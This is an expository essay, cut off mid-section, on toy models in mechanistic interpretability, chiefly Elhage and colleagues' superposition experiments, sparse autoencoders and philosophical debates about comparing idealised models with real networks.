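# Toy Models in Mechanistic Interpretability and Their Relation to Trained Networks

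## What toy models are and what they are compared with

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by finding the internal parts that perform the computation. Much of its theory comes from toy models, which are deliberately simplified networks that researchers study in the hope of learning about other networks. The network they hope to learn about, called the target, is usually a full-scale network, meaning one that a company or laboratory has trained on natural data, such as text or photographs, for practical use. The main examples are the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

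### The parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers (an encoded text or image) into another (for instance, a probability for each possible next word). Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear rule. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A neuron is one position in a layer, and its activation is a single number. A layer of 768 neurons therefore produces 768 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in 768-dimensional space.

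Training sets a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the desired outputs. It usually starts with random weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. Repeating this update many times is called gradient descent. The designers choose the architecture, data, loss and update rule, but not the final weights.

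In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and loss value in a full-scale network, so nothing about the learning process is hidden. In their view, the network is hard to understand because it is complex. Kästner and Crook describe the same difficulty from a philosophical perspective in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They note that training automatically adjusts millions or even billions of parameters, and that how the resulting structure produces the outputs often remains unknown.

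Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, for each token position. Two types of component read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of all earlier components. This additive structure lets researchers divide the computation into contributions from single components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

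### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a left-facing curve in an image or positive sentiment in a sentence. Researchers usually take each feature to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. If each direction coincided with a single neuron, one could identify the features by examining neurons one at a time, but this seems to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions.

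Researchers have not fully agreed on what a feature is. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network may detect that humans have not yet noticed. The third, which they preferred, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. It also refers to a larger network than the one under study, so it gives no direct way to check a proposed list of features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that researchers use the word both for a property of the input and for the component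 inside the network that encodes it. Philosophers call the property the content of a representation and the component its vehicle. In those terms, the feature is the content and its direction is the vehicle.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it formally as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information between them. One much-studied circuit performs indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other. The circuit consists of the attention heads that locate the names, discount the repeated one and copy the remaining one to the output.

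To find feature directions in a full-scale network, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on activations recorded at one place in the first. An encoder turns each activation h into a longer list of numbers z, commonly four to eight times as long, and a decoder D rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, one for each entry of z. The standard objective is to minimise ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, and the second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries of z, weighted by λ. Minimising both favours descriptions that use few directions at a time. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the slope of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not use it. Designers also tend to fix the length of each direction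 at one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions, with no real gain in sparsity. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. The objective does not measure whether the learned directions are the ones that the original network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports artificial data on which several versions reconstructed activations well while recovering almost none of the true features.

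### Three things called toy models

The term "toy model" comes from physics, and its meaning is somewhat different in machine learning. Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, notes that physicists can simplify their models but not the data, which come from nature, whereas machine-learning researchers can simplify the network and the data independently. Liu therefore counts even a full-sized network trained on artificial tasks as a toy model. In the narrower usage, the network itself must be simple, but the term still covers quite different kinds of objects.

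The most familiar toy models are small trained networks. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data, in one case with five invented features and only two dimensions to represent them. Such a network differs from a language model in size and data, but it is also trained by gradient descent on a loss. Anyone can run, alter and retrain it.

In compiled networks, a person or a program sets the weights without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for programs written in RASP, a small programming language whose instructions match the operations of a transformer. The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values that each operation can produce. It then turns operations on single positions into MLPs and operations that move information between positions into attention heads, assigns them to layers,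 and writes out the weight matrices. One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The resulting transformer has a residual stream of 14 dimensions: twelve hold the encoded input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the fraction. Each variable has its own reserved part of the stream, which makes the stream easy to read but wastes space.

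Lindner and colleagues say that these compiled networks are not necessarily realistic, although training could in principle produce such weights. There is now some evidence that training does produce similar programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed the process and extracted RASP programs from trained transformers. They often recovered simple programs from networks that had learned a task well enough to handle inputs longer than those in training. The networks were small and the tasks were algorithmic or drawn from formal languages, so the result connects compiled networks with small trained ones but not with language models.

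Idealised networks exist only as mathematical descriptions. The best-known example has infinitely wide layers. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that training becomes much simpler in this limit, because a fixed function of pairs of inputs, the kernel, governs how the network's output changes. The kernel depends only on the network's depth, its non-linear rule and the spread of its initial weights. For a squared-error loss, the output follows a linear differential equation, which mathematicians know how to solve. Simon and colleagues compare the approach to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which also describes real gas in a finite container.

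No computer can hold an infinitely wide network, so no actual system fits the description of this idealised network. The philosopher Thomson-Jones uses the term "missing system" for a system that scientists describe as if it were concrete, although nothing fits the description. Researchers have still compared the infinite limit with real networks by calculating what the limit implies and measuring what finite networks do. *Neural Tangent Kernel* reported that wide networks behave much as the limit predicts. A larger study, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee and colleagues, 2020), found that this correspondence breaks down when training uses a large learning rate (the step size η) or weight decay, a common practice of steadily shrinking the weights.

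The choice of limit also matters, because two idealisations of the same architecture can differ in whether they learn features, which is what interpretability researchers want to study. In the limit just described, the activations inside the network barely change during training, so the network does not learn features. Simon and colleagues explain that scaling the final layer by one over the width, instead of one over the square root of the width, gives a different infinite limit, in which features do form.

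Doubts about whether something that does not exist can resemble anything real apply to idealised networks, but not obviously to small trained networks or compiled ones, which exist and run. Small trained networks are also trained networks, so contrasting "toy models" with "trained networks" puts the line in the wrong place. The open question is how a small trained network relates to a full-scale one. Elhage and colleagues drew the line between these two. They argued that because their toy models are neural networks, neural networks show superposition in at least some conditions, but "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

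### What a toy model offers that a language model does not

The main attraction of toy models is ground truth, a correct description that researchers have because they built it in. With synthetic data, for example, they write the list of "true features" themselves. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so results can't be checked against one, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, identify this as a central problem for work on sparse autoencoders. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single such list exists, and suggest that different ways of dividing up a network may serve different purposes.

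How much the researcher knows in advance depends on the kind of toy model. In a compiled network, the researcher knows both the features and the algorithm. In a small trained network, the researcher knows which features the data contain but must discover which of them the network learns to represent, and how. This is tractable because the network may be small enough for a person to inspect every weight and, in favourable cases, to derive the behaviour mathematically.

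The usual alternative is to study one narrow behaviour in a large model. Researchers choose a behaviour, assemble prompts that call for it, and look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on those prompts. The circuit for indirect object identification was found this way. The great advantage of this approach is that researchers study the large model directly and don't have to generalise from a small one. Its drawback is that the explanations are incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, an analysis may identify one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and most current methods explain how a model produces a single token, not how its behaviour unfolds over a long answer.

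Kästner and Crook argue more generally that separate explanations of particular outputs do not amount to an understanding of how the whole system works, which one needs to anticipate its behaviour in new situations. Partial knowledge can still be useful. They cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which labelled an apple as a phone when it had a note reading "phone" stuck to it. This error was easy to explain without a full account of CLIP, because researchers had already found neurons in it that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. But they could not say what else in CLIP might produce similar errors, whereas a complete analysis of a small network can rule out such surprises for that network.

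### External validity

The value of a complete analysis of a small network depends on its external validity, the degree to which its results hold in other systems. The Ising model of magnetism, which *Emergence and the Ising model* (2024) presents as emblematic of toy models in physics, illustrates this. It replaces a magnetic material with a lattice of points, each with a spin s of +1 or −1. In the simplest version, the energy is −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ, where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs, J is the strength of their interaction and h is the external magnetic field. When J is positive, neighbours have lower energy if they point the same way. Real magnets lose their spontaneous magnetisation above their Curie temperature, and the model reproduces this change although it leaves out nearly everything else about the material. Liu even credits it with predicting the Curie temperature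 of some materials.

In the 1920s, Ernst Ising solved the model for a one-dimensional chain and found no phase transition at any temperature above absolute zero. He wrongly concluded that a three-dimensional lattice would have none either, when even a two-dimensional square lattice has one. The phase transition is preserved when atoms are reduced to plus and minus signs, but not when three dimensions are reduced to one. External validity therefore has to be judged for each result rather than for a model as a whole, and it may be hard to tell in advance which simplification will matter.

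Liu reports a common criticism that what works in a toy neural network may fail in a real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons. The second possibility is harder to deal with, because similar outcomes in the two networks would then not be evidence of a shared mechanism. Liu proposes moving from the toy model to the real one by changing one aspect of the network or the data at a time, and looking for the point where the behaviour changes. The same problem arises between large models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a mechanism found in one language model should be expected in another.

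Three questions follow about toy models. The first is whether they can be compared with full-scale networks at all, given that some of them have no instances. The second is what the comparisons so far have found. The third is what toy models are for. In philosophy of science, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) call the epistemic goal of toy modelling an unsettled question in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, and they defend the proposal that such models serve to give individual scientists understanding. A toy network might do that by explaining how full-scale networks work, or it might only help researchers decide what to look for in them.

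## What a fully known small network shows: the superposition experiments

Elhage and colleagues built their toy models to find out whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions and still recover them. Other researchers had already proposed this idea, called superposition, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. The simplest of their networks can be worked through by hand.

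### The network and its data

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses this list into m numbers, h = Wx. The network then expands h with the same matrix turned on its side (its transpose, Wᵀ), adds a list of constants b called biases, and applies a ReLU:

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring the output x' as close as possible to the input x. Each column Wᵢ of W is the direction that stands for feature i. The network represents the feature if the column's length is near one and leaves it out if the length is near zero. For i ≠ j, the entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which measures how much feature j leaks into the output for feature i. These entries would all be zero without leakage, but m dimensions have room for only m directions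 at right angles to one another.

The loss is a squared error in which some features count for more than others:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and it stands in for how much the feature would improve a real network's predictions.

Elhage and colleagues made three assumptions about the data, each of which they thought true of natural data. The first is that features are sparse, since most tokens in a text do not refer to, say, Martin Luther King. Each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second is that there are more useful features than neurons, since a language model might benefit from a feature for every person anyone has written about. The third is that features differ in importance. In most of the experiments, the features are also independent and have the same density p, as a simplification. Elhage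 and colleagues think of x as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, but the calculations do not depend on this.

### Why the ReLU matters

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and its loss has roughly this form:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, an improvement Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference, which grows when directions overlap. For independent features, a linear network does best by giving the m most important ones a dimension each and dropping the rest, as would principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for compressing data. Sparsity doesn't change this, because making all the features rarer scales both sums down by the same factor.

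The ReLU breaks this proportionality. When features are very sparse, the inputs with exactly one active feature matter most. If feature i is active with the value 1, the error on the output for another feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ). A negative dot product then causes no error, because the ReLU turns the negative result into zero, the correct output for an inactive feature. A slightly negative bias can also cancel a small positive dot product. Overlapping directions still cause errors when two features are active together, but this happens with probability p² for any given pair, whereas each feature is active with probability p. As p falls, the error from sharing a dimension therefore shrinks much faster than the benefit of representing another feature.

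### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single hidden dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. One solution is to keep only the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. The network then reproduces x₁ perfectly and outputs a constant for x₂, ideally its mean, p/2. The loss is I times the variance of x₂. Since the average of x₂² is p/3, this comes to

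I(p/3 − p²/4).

The other solution is to store the two features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with zero biases. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair antipodal. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the larger feature comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller feature comes out as zero. Both errors thus equal the smaller of the two values. For two independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average square of the smaller one is ∫₀¹ t²·2(1 − t) dt = 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

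(1 + I)p²/6.

The two losses are equal when p = 4I/(2 + 5I). This gives p = 4/7, or about 0.57, for equally important features, and p = 0.16 when the second feature is one tenth as important as the first. Superposition has the lower loss when p is below this value.

| Density p | Antipodal, I = 1 | Second feature dropped, I = 1 | Antipodal, I = 0.1 | Second feature dropped, I = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
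| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 |
| 0.16 | 0.0085 | 0.0469 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 | 0.0599 | 0.0109 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 | 0.1833 | 0.0083 |

The linear network, which has no ReLU, provides a check. With the best biases, its loss at W = [1, −1] is (1 + I)(p/3 − p²/4), which at every density is higher than the loss from dropping the second feature.

If the second feature is more important, the alternative to superposition is to drop the first, and the crossing moves to p = 4/(5 + 2I), which is again 0.16 at I = 10. On a chart of importance against density, superposition should therefore occupy a region that peaks at p = 4/7 when the two features are equally important and slopes down on both sides.

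Elhage and colleagues drew such a chart in two ways and called it a phase diagram, by analogy with charts of ice, water and steam. For the theoretical version, they calculated the losses of W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] and marked which was lowest. For the experimental version, they trained networks across importances from 0.1 to 10 and densities from 1 to 0.01. Both charts contain the same three regions, in which the network leaves out the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores it in superposition. In the theoretical version, the best solution switches abruptly at the boundary, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. The same happens in the worked example, where for I = 1 the slope of the lowest available loss jumps from 0.05 to 0.38 as p falls through 4/7.

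The boundary between the regions is only approximate, because training need not end at exactly [1, −1]. Increasing both weights to about 1.06 in magnitude lowers the antipodal loss at p = 4/7 by about 3 per cent. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found that in some places the best weights change smoothly with density, which explains why the experimental chart is blurry near the point where the three regions meet. He also found a solution for when both features are dense and important, in which both weights are near 1/√2 and the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. This solution probably appears only because the network has no biases. Without biases, the network cannot output the mean of a dropped feature, so dropping one gives a loss of Ip/3. With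 biases, averaging gives a loss of (1 + I)/2 times (p/3 − p²/4), which is never less than the loss from dropping the less important feature.

How well the network recovers a stored feature also depends on how it reads the hidden value. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variance of both, whereas the best linear decoder recovers only half. This matches the formulas above, which show that for I = 1 the antipodal network fails to recover 2p/(4 − 3p) of the variance. That share is about 5 per cent at p = 0.1 and approaches zero as p does. Shi and colleagues therefore count overlapping features as being in superposition only if a stated kind of decoder can recover each of them to a stated accuracy.

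### Pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. With dense features, the network kept the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, just as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, at first in antipodal pairs. The less important features shared dimensions first. At the highest sparsity, all the features were in superposition, and some pairs had positive dot products, which the network offset with negative biases. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in essentially the same way.

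To study the arrangement of the directions, Elhage and colleagues then made all features equally important and trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. For each feature they calculated what fraction of a dimension it had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. A feature in an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features at the corners of an equilateral triangle have dot products of −1/2 with one another, so each scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

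These fractions clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 rather than varying smoothly with sparsity. Each value corresponds to a regular arrangement of features, namely a tetrahedron, a triangle, an antipodal pair, a pentagon and a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). The 400 features split into small groups, and each group occupied its own few dimensions at right angles to the others, so features interfered only within their group.

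Elhage and colleagues explain these shapes by comparing them to solutions of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on the surface of a sphere. If the represented features all have length one and the biases are zero, the feature benefit is constant and training only has to reduce the interference. This also amounts to spreading points over a sphere, but with a different formula for the repulsion. The analogy accounts for the regularity of the shapes, but it assumes identical features. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon rarer than the others, its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement switched to two antipodal pairs, and the network dropped the fifth feature.

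Correlations between features also change the geometry. Features that often occurred together tended to take directions at right angles, or neighbouring directions if there was no room for that, while features that never occurred together tended to become antipodal. When two features always occurred together and there was room for only one, the network stored their sum, (a + b)/√2. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats these results as preliminary. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that with correlated features and very few hidden dimensions, a ReLU network arranged its features in a circle given by the data's principal components. With six or more dimensions, it returned to antipodal pairs. In the circular arrangement, correlated features can reinforce one another, so some of the interference is helpful. The claim that linear networks never use superposition therefore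 holds only for independent features.

### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far have no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating the hidden space replaces W with OW, where O is a rotation matrix, but leaves WᵀW and every output unchanged. The individual hidden values therefore have no special meaning, so these networks can show superposition but not why a neuron would be polysemantic. Shi and colleagues add that neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, which happens when a set of perpendicular features is rotated out of alignment with the neurons.

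Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives each hidden number a role of its own, and trained networks with 10 features and 5 neurons. At densities above about 0.5, each neuron represented one feature. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each kept their own neuron, and the other two neurons represented the next three features in a kind of binary code. Below 0.04, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. A weakness of this design is that the hidden ReLU doesn't help the network copy its inputs, and with enough features or an added bias, training finds weights that avoid its effect.

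A third design makes the hidden ReLU necessary by changing the task. The inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output their absolute values. A network can do this with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues found that a network with three features and six neurons learned this method. They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. With dense features, every neuron responded to a single feature. A few neurons became slightly polysemantic at a density of 0.1, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.001. At densities in between, the same network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

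The weights of one such network show part of the method. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. When A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but incorrectly adds 4 to B's. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's output whenever A would cause this error, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. The network thus limits interference with A's output at the expense of B's. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of this arrangement in the network and believe that most of the remaining weights act as small biases.

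Elhage and colleagues concluded from these networks that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. The absolute value is an easy test, because each output depends on only one input, and they left open whether it is typical of computation in superposition. They also could not say how much extra computation superposition makes possible. They explain in a footnote that comparing losses does not measure this, because superposition appears when the data become sparser, so networks with different amounts of superposition are performing different tasks.

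### The choice of which networks to display

Gradient descent does not always reach the lowest possible loss, especially in very small networks, so Elhage and colleagues trained many copies. For each point of the two-feature phase diagram, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For the study of stretched pentagons, they fitted each network several times and kept the best. They selected most heavily in the experiment with 10 features and 5 neurons, where they displayed only the network with the lowest loss out of every 1,000 they trained.

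A network chosen in this way is good evidence about which solution has the lowest loss, but weaker evidence about what a single training run will produce. Developers of large language models cannot train a thousand copies and keep the best. Elhage and colleagues report that typical solutions were often similar to the displayed ones but less regular. One reason may be that, in McGrath's exact calculation, some combinations of density and importance have two separate minima, and near a phase boundary training can reach the better one from a much smaller range of starting points than the worse one.

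The selection probably matters less for larger networks. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimise than those with three, so some of the need to select comes from using networks small enough to draw easily. The general finding that sparse features lead to superposition also does not depend on picking one run in a thousand. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic experiments, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI described the results as surprisingly easy to replicate. The exact codes that five neurons use for ten features need more caution because they come from the most heavily selected runs.

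### Training on small datasets

In the original experiments, the network never saw the same example twice because the researchers could generate unlimited data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets of different sizes. They used 10,000 features of density 0.001, so about ten were active in each example. The main experiments used only two hidden dimensions. They also rescaled each input to length one, which makes single examples easier to memorise.

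When Henighan and colleagues used small datasets, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, so the network had stored the examples and not the features. When the datasets were large, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these extremes, the weights were hard to interpret, and the error on new data rose and then fell again as the datasets grew. Researchers had already observed this pattern, called double descent, in other networks. It is surprising because one would expect more data always to help.

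Two outside researchers repeated the work, and their results suggest that the pattern is reliable but the dataset size at which it changes is not. Marius Hobbhahn found the same pattern with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn also found the three regimes, but his networks began to learn features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Their error on new data reached about 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the discrepancy.

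Jermyn also tested two explanations of what sets this size. The first was that memorisation ends when the penalty on large weights leaves no room for more examples. A stronger penalty should then have brought the change forward, but it had no visible effect. The second explanation, that the network has to see each feature several times in different combinations, fitted better. Across different densities, the networks began to learn features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, though the pattern was less clear with more hidden dimensions.

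Generalising from toy models is difficult because directions in the same network, trained on data from the same source, represented features in one case and single examples in the other. A language model trains on a large but finite collection of text, in which some features are common and others appear only a few times. Henighan and colleagues suggest that overfitting in general might consist of storing data points instead of features, but they call this theory naive and leave open whether it applies to real models.

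### Proofs, experiments and conjectures

Some results about these networks are mathematically certain, including the losses in the two-feature example and the point where they cross. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyses networks with two hidden dimensions and finds that regular polygons with five to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. Training can settle at such a point, but the result does not establish how often this happens. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) treats a simplified version without biases and with an odd power in place of the ReLU. It proves that a non-linear network that keeps its features at right angles has an optimal loss of the same order as a linear network. In that version, the non-linearity therefore does not greatly reduce the loss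 unless the feature directions overlap.

Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, also limit how much superposition is possible. Elhage and colleagues prove that if their network accurately recovers every input with at most k of its n features active, and if its weight matrix preserves the lengths of sparse inputs well enough, then the number of dimensions m must be at least a constant times k log(n/k). If the fraction of active features is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, so the number of features a network can recover grows only in proportion to its dimensions, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

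*Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if the features use up all the available capacity, they must form tight frames, which are sets of vectors spread evenly over the dimensions they share. Trained networks are observed to come close to using all their capacity, but the paper does not derive this.

There is fairly strong evidence that the particular shapes depend on the details of the toy model. Kshitij Sachan, who reproduced the phase diagrams at Redwood Research, found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) examined a network that squares its activations instead of applying a ReLU. The network's phase diagram was similar to the original, but its features always formed one large group rather than many small polygons and polyhedra.

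The results also depend on the network's size. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the original network with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of nearly equal length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The first group, which the network represented, grew with the width until it included every feature. This transition was continuous, unlike the abrupt switch in the two-feature case. It occurred at a width proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at a time, which matches the compressed-sensing limit. Guo and colleagues predicted the loss well by treating the overlaps between directions as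 random noise, without using regular shapes such as pentagons or tetrahedra. They associate those shapes with networks that have only a few dimensions and a few active features at a time. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so if the toy model applies to them at all, the random-noise description is probably more relevant.

These experiments support only conjectures about full-scale networks. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would generalise, but they ranked their findings by how likely each was to do so. They expected superposition itself to carry over, along with the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons, partly because the toy networks matched what researchers had informally observed in the neurons of larger models.

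*Toy Models of Superposition* says that superposition is "perhaps" linked to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. When feature directions overlap, small changes to many unimportant features can add up to a large error on an important one. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such inputs. The paper expresses much less confidence that trained networks share the toy networks' geometry, which it says might be "too elegant to be true", or their pattern of learning, in which features jumped suddenly from one fraction of a dimension to another while the loss dropped.

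Later work on toy networks has supported this ranking. The shapes change with the activation function, the correlations in the data, the size of the dataset and the width of the network, but nearly all of these networks store more features than they have dimensions. However, the researchers built sparse features into the data every time, so these results cannot establish that natural text or images consist of such features.

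## The objection that a model without instances cannot be compared with anything

Asking whether superposition in small networks also occurs in large ones assumes that researchers can compare the two. Several philosophers of science see a problem with such comparisons when the model describes something that does not exist. Their usual examples are frictionless planes, infinitely large populations and pendulums with massless strings. Infinitely wide networks are another example, and the larger network that Elhage and colleagues imagined as the source of their inputs may be one too.

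### The argument and where it comes from

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To compare a model with its target is to find properties that both of them have.
2. Only a system that exists as a concrete thing has properties such as a period of swing or a firing rate.
3. Some models describe systems that have no instance, because nothing actual fits the description.
4. Therefore, nobody can compare those models with a target.

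The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that such comparisons are possible has to reject at least one of them.

The idea that comparison means finding shared properties comes from the philosopher Ronald Giere. In 1988 he proposed that scientists specify a model system and then claim that it is similar to a real system in certain respects and to certain degrees. Salis's *The Nature of Model-World Comparisons* examines at length one of his examples, the claim that the positions and velocities of the earth and moon are very similar to those of a two-particle Newtonian system. Giere thought the two-particle system was an abstract object that scientists create by defining it. Salis cites two critics of this view. R. I. G. Hughes saw no obvious sense in which an abstract object could be similar to a concrete one. Martin Thomson-Jones argued that abstract objects cannot share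 the relevant properties, because they are not in space or time and so have no positions or velocities. An abstract pendulum does not swing either, which is why the second premise requires a concrete thing, not just something that exists.

Thomson-Jones (2010), in *Missing Systems And The Face Value Practice*, also gave the third premise a precise form. A system counts as missing only if nothing actual fits its description and competent scientists recognise this from the outset. The second condition separates missing systems from mistakes. Scientists often talk as though missing systems existed, and Thomson-Jones considers three explanations of this practice but finds them all unsatisfactory. The descriptions might be about abstract objects, abstract things that contain properties, or mathematical structures.

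A measure of similarity that Salis discusses, by Michael Weisberg, makes the difficulty easy to see:

S(m, t) = (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ|) / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ| + |Mₘ − Tₘ| + |Tₐ − Mₐ| + |Tₘ − Mₘ|)

Here Mₐ and Mₘ are the sets of the model's attributes and mechanisms, Tₐ and Tₘ are the target's, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. The measure S is the number of shared features divided by the number of all features. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if nothing is shared. If a model system does not exist, and so has no attributes or mechanisms, then Mₐ and Mₘ are empty and S is 0 for every target. An ideal pendulum would be no more similar to a clock's pendulum than to a rabbit. Weisberg tries to avoid this result by comparing mathematical descriptions of the model and the target. Salis replies that the model's description still refers to hypothetical things,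 such as populations of predators and prey, and that the match depends on whether those things can have the features in question.

None of these philosophers concludes that scientists should stop using such models. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Models and Fictions in Science*, assumes that scientists learn about the real world by studying imaginary systems, and asks how. He notes that readers easily compare the events of *Animal Farm* with those in Soviet Russia. The objection is therefore most useful as a test for theories of comparison, since a theory that rules out something scientists do successfully is probably wrong. Arthur Fine denies that there is anything to explain beyond the fact that science uses fictions and they sometimes help. Godfrey-Smith (2019), in *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals*, disagrees because he thinks the usefulness of fictions raises real questions, much as the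 usefulness of mathematics does. An explanation might also help interpretability researchers decide when to trust a result from an idealised network.

### Models as fictions

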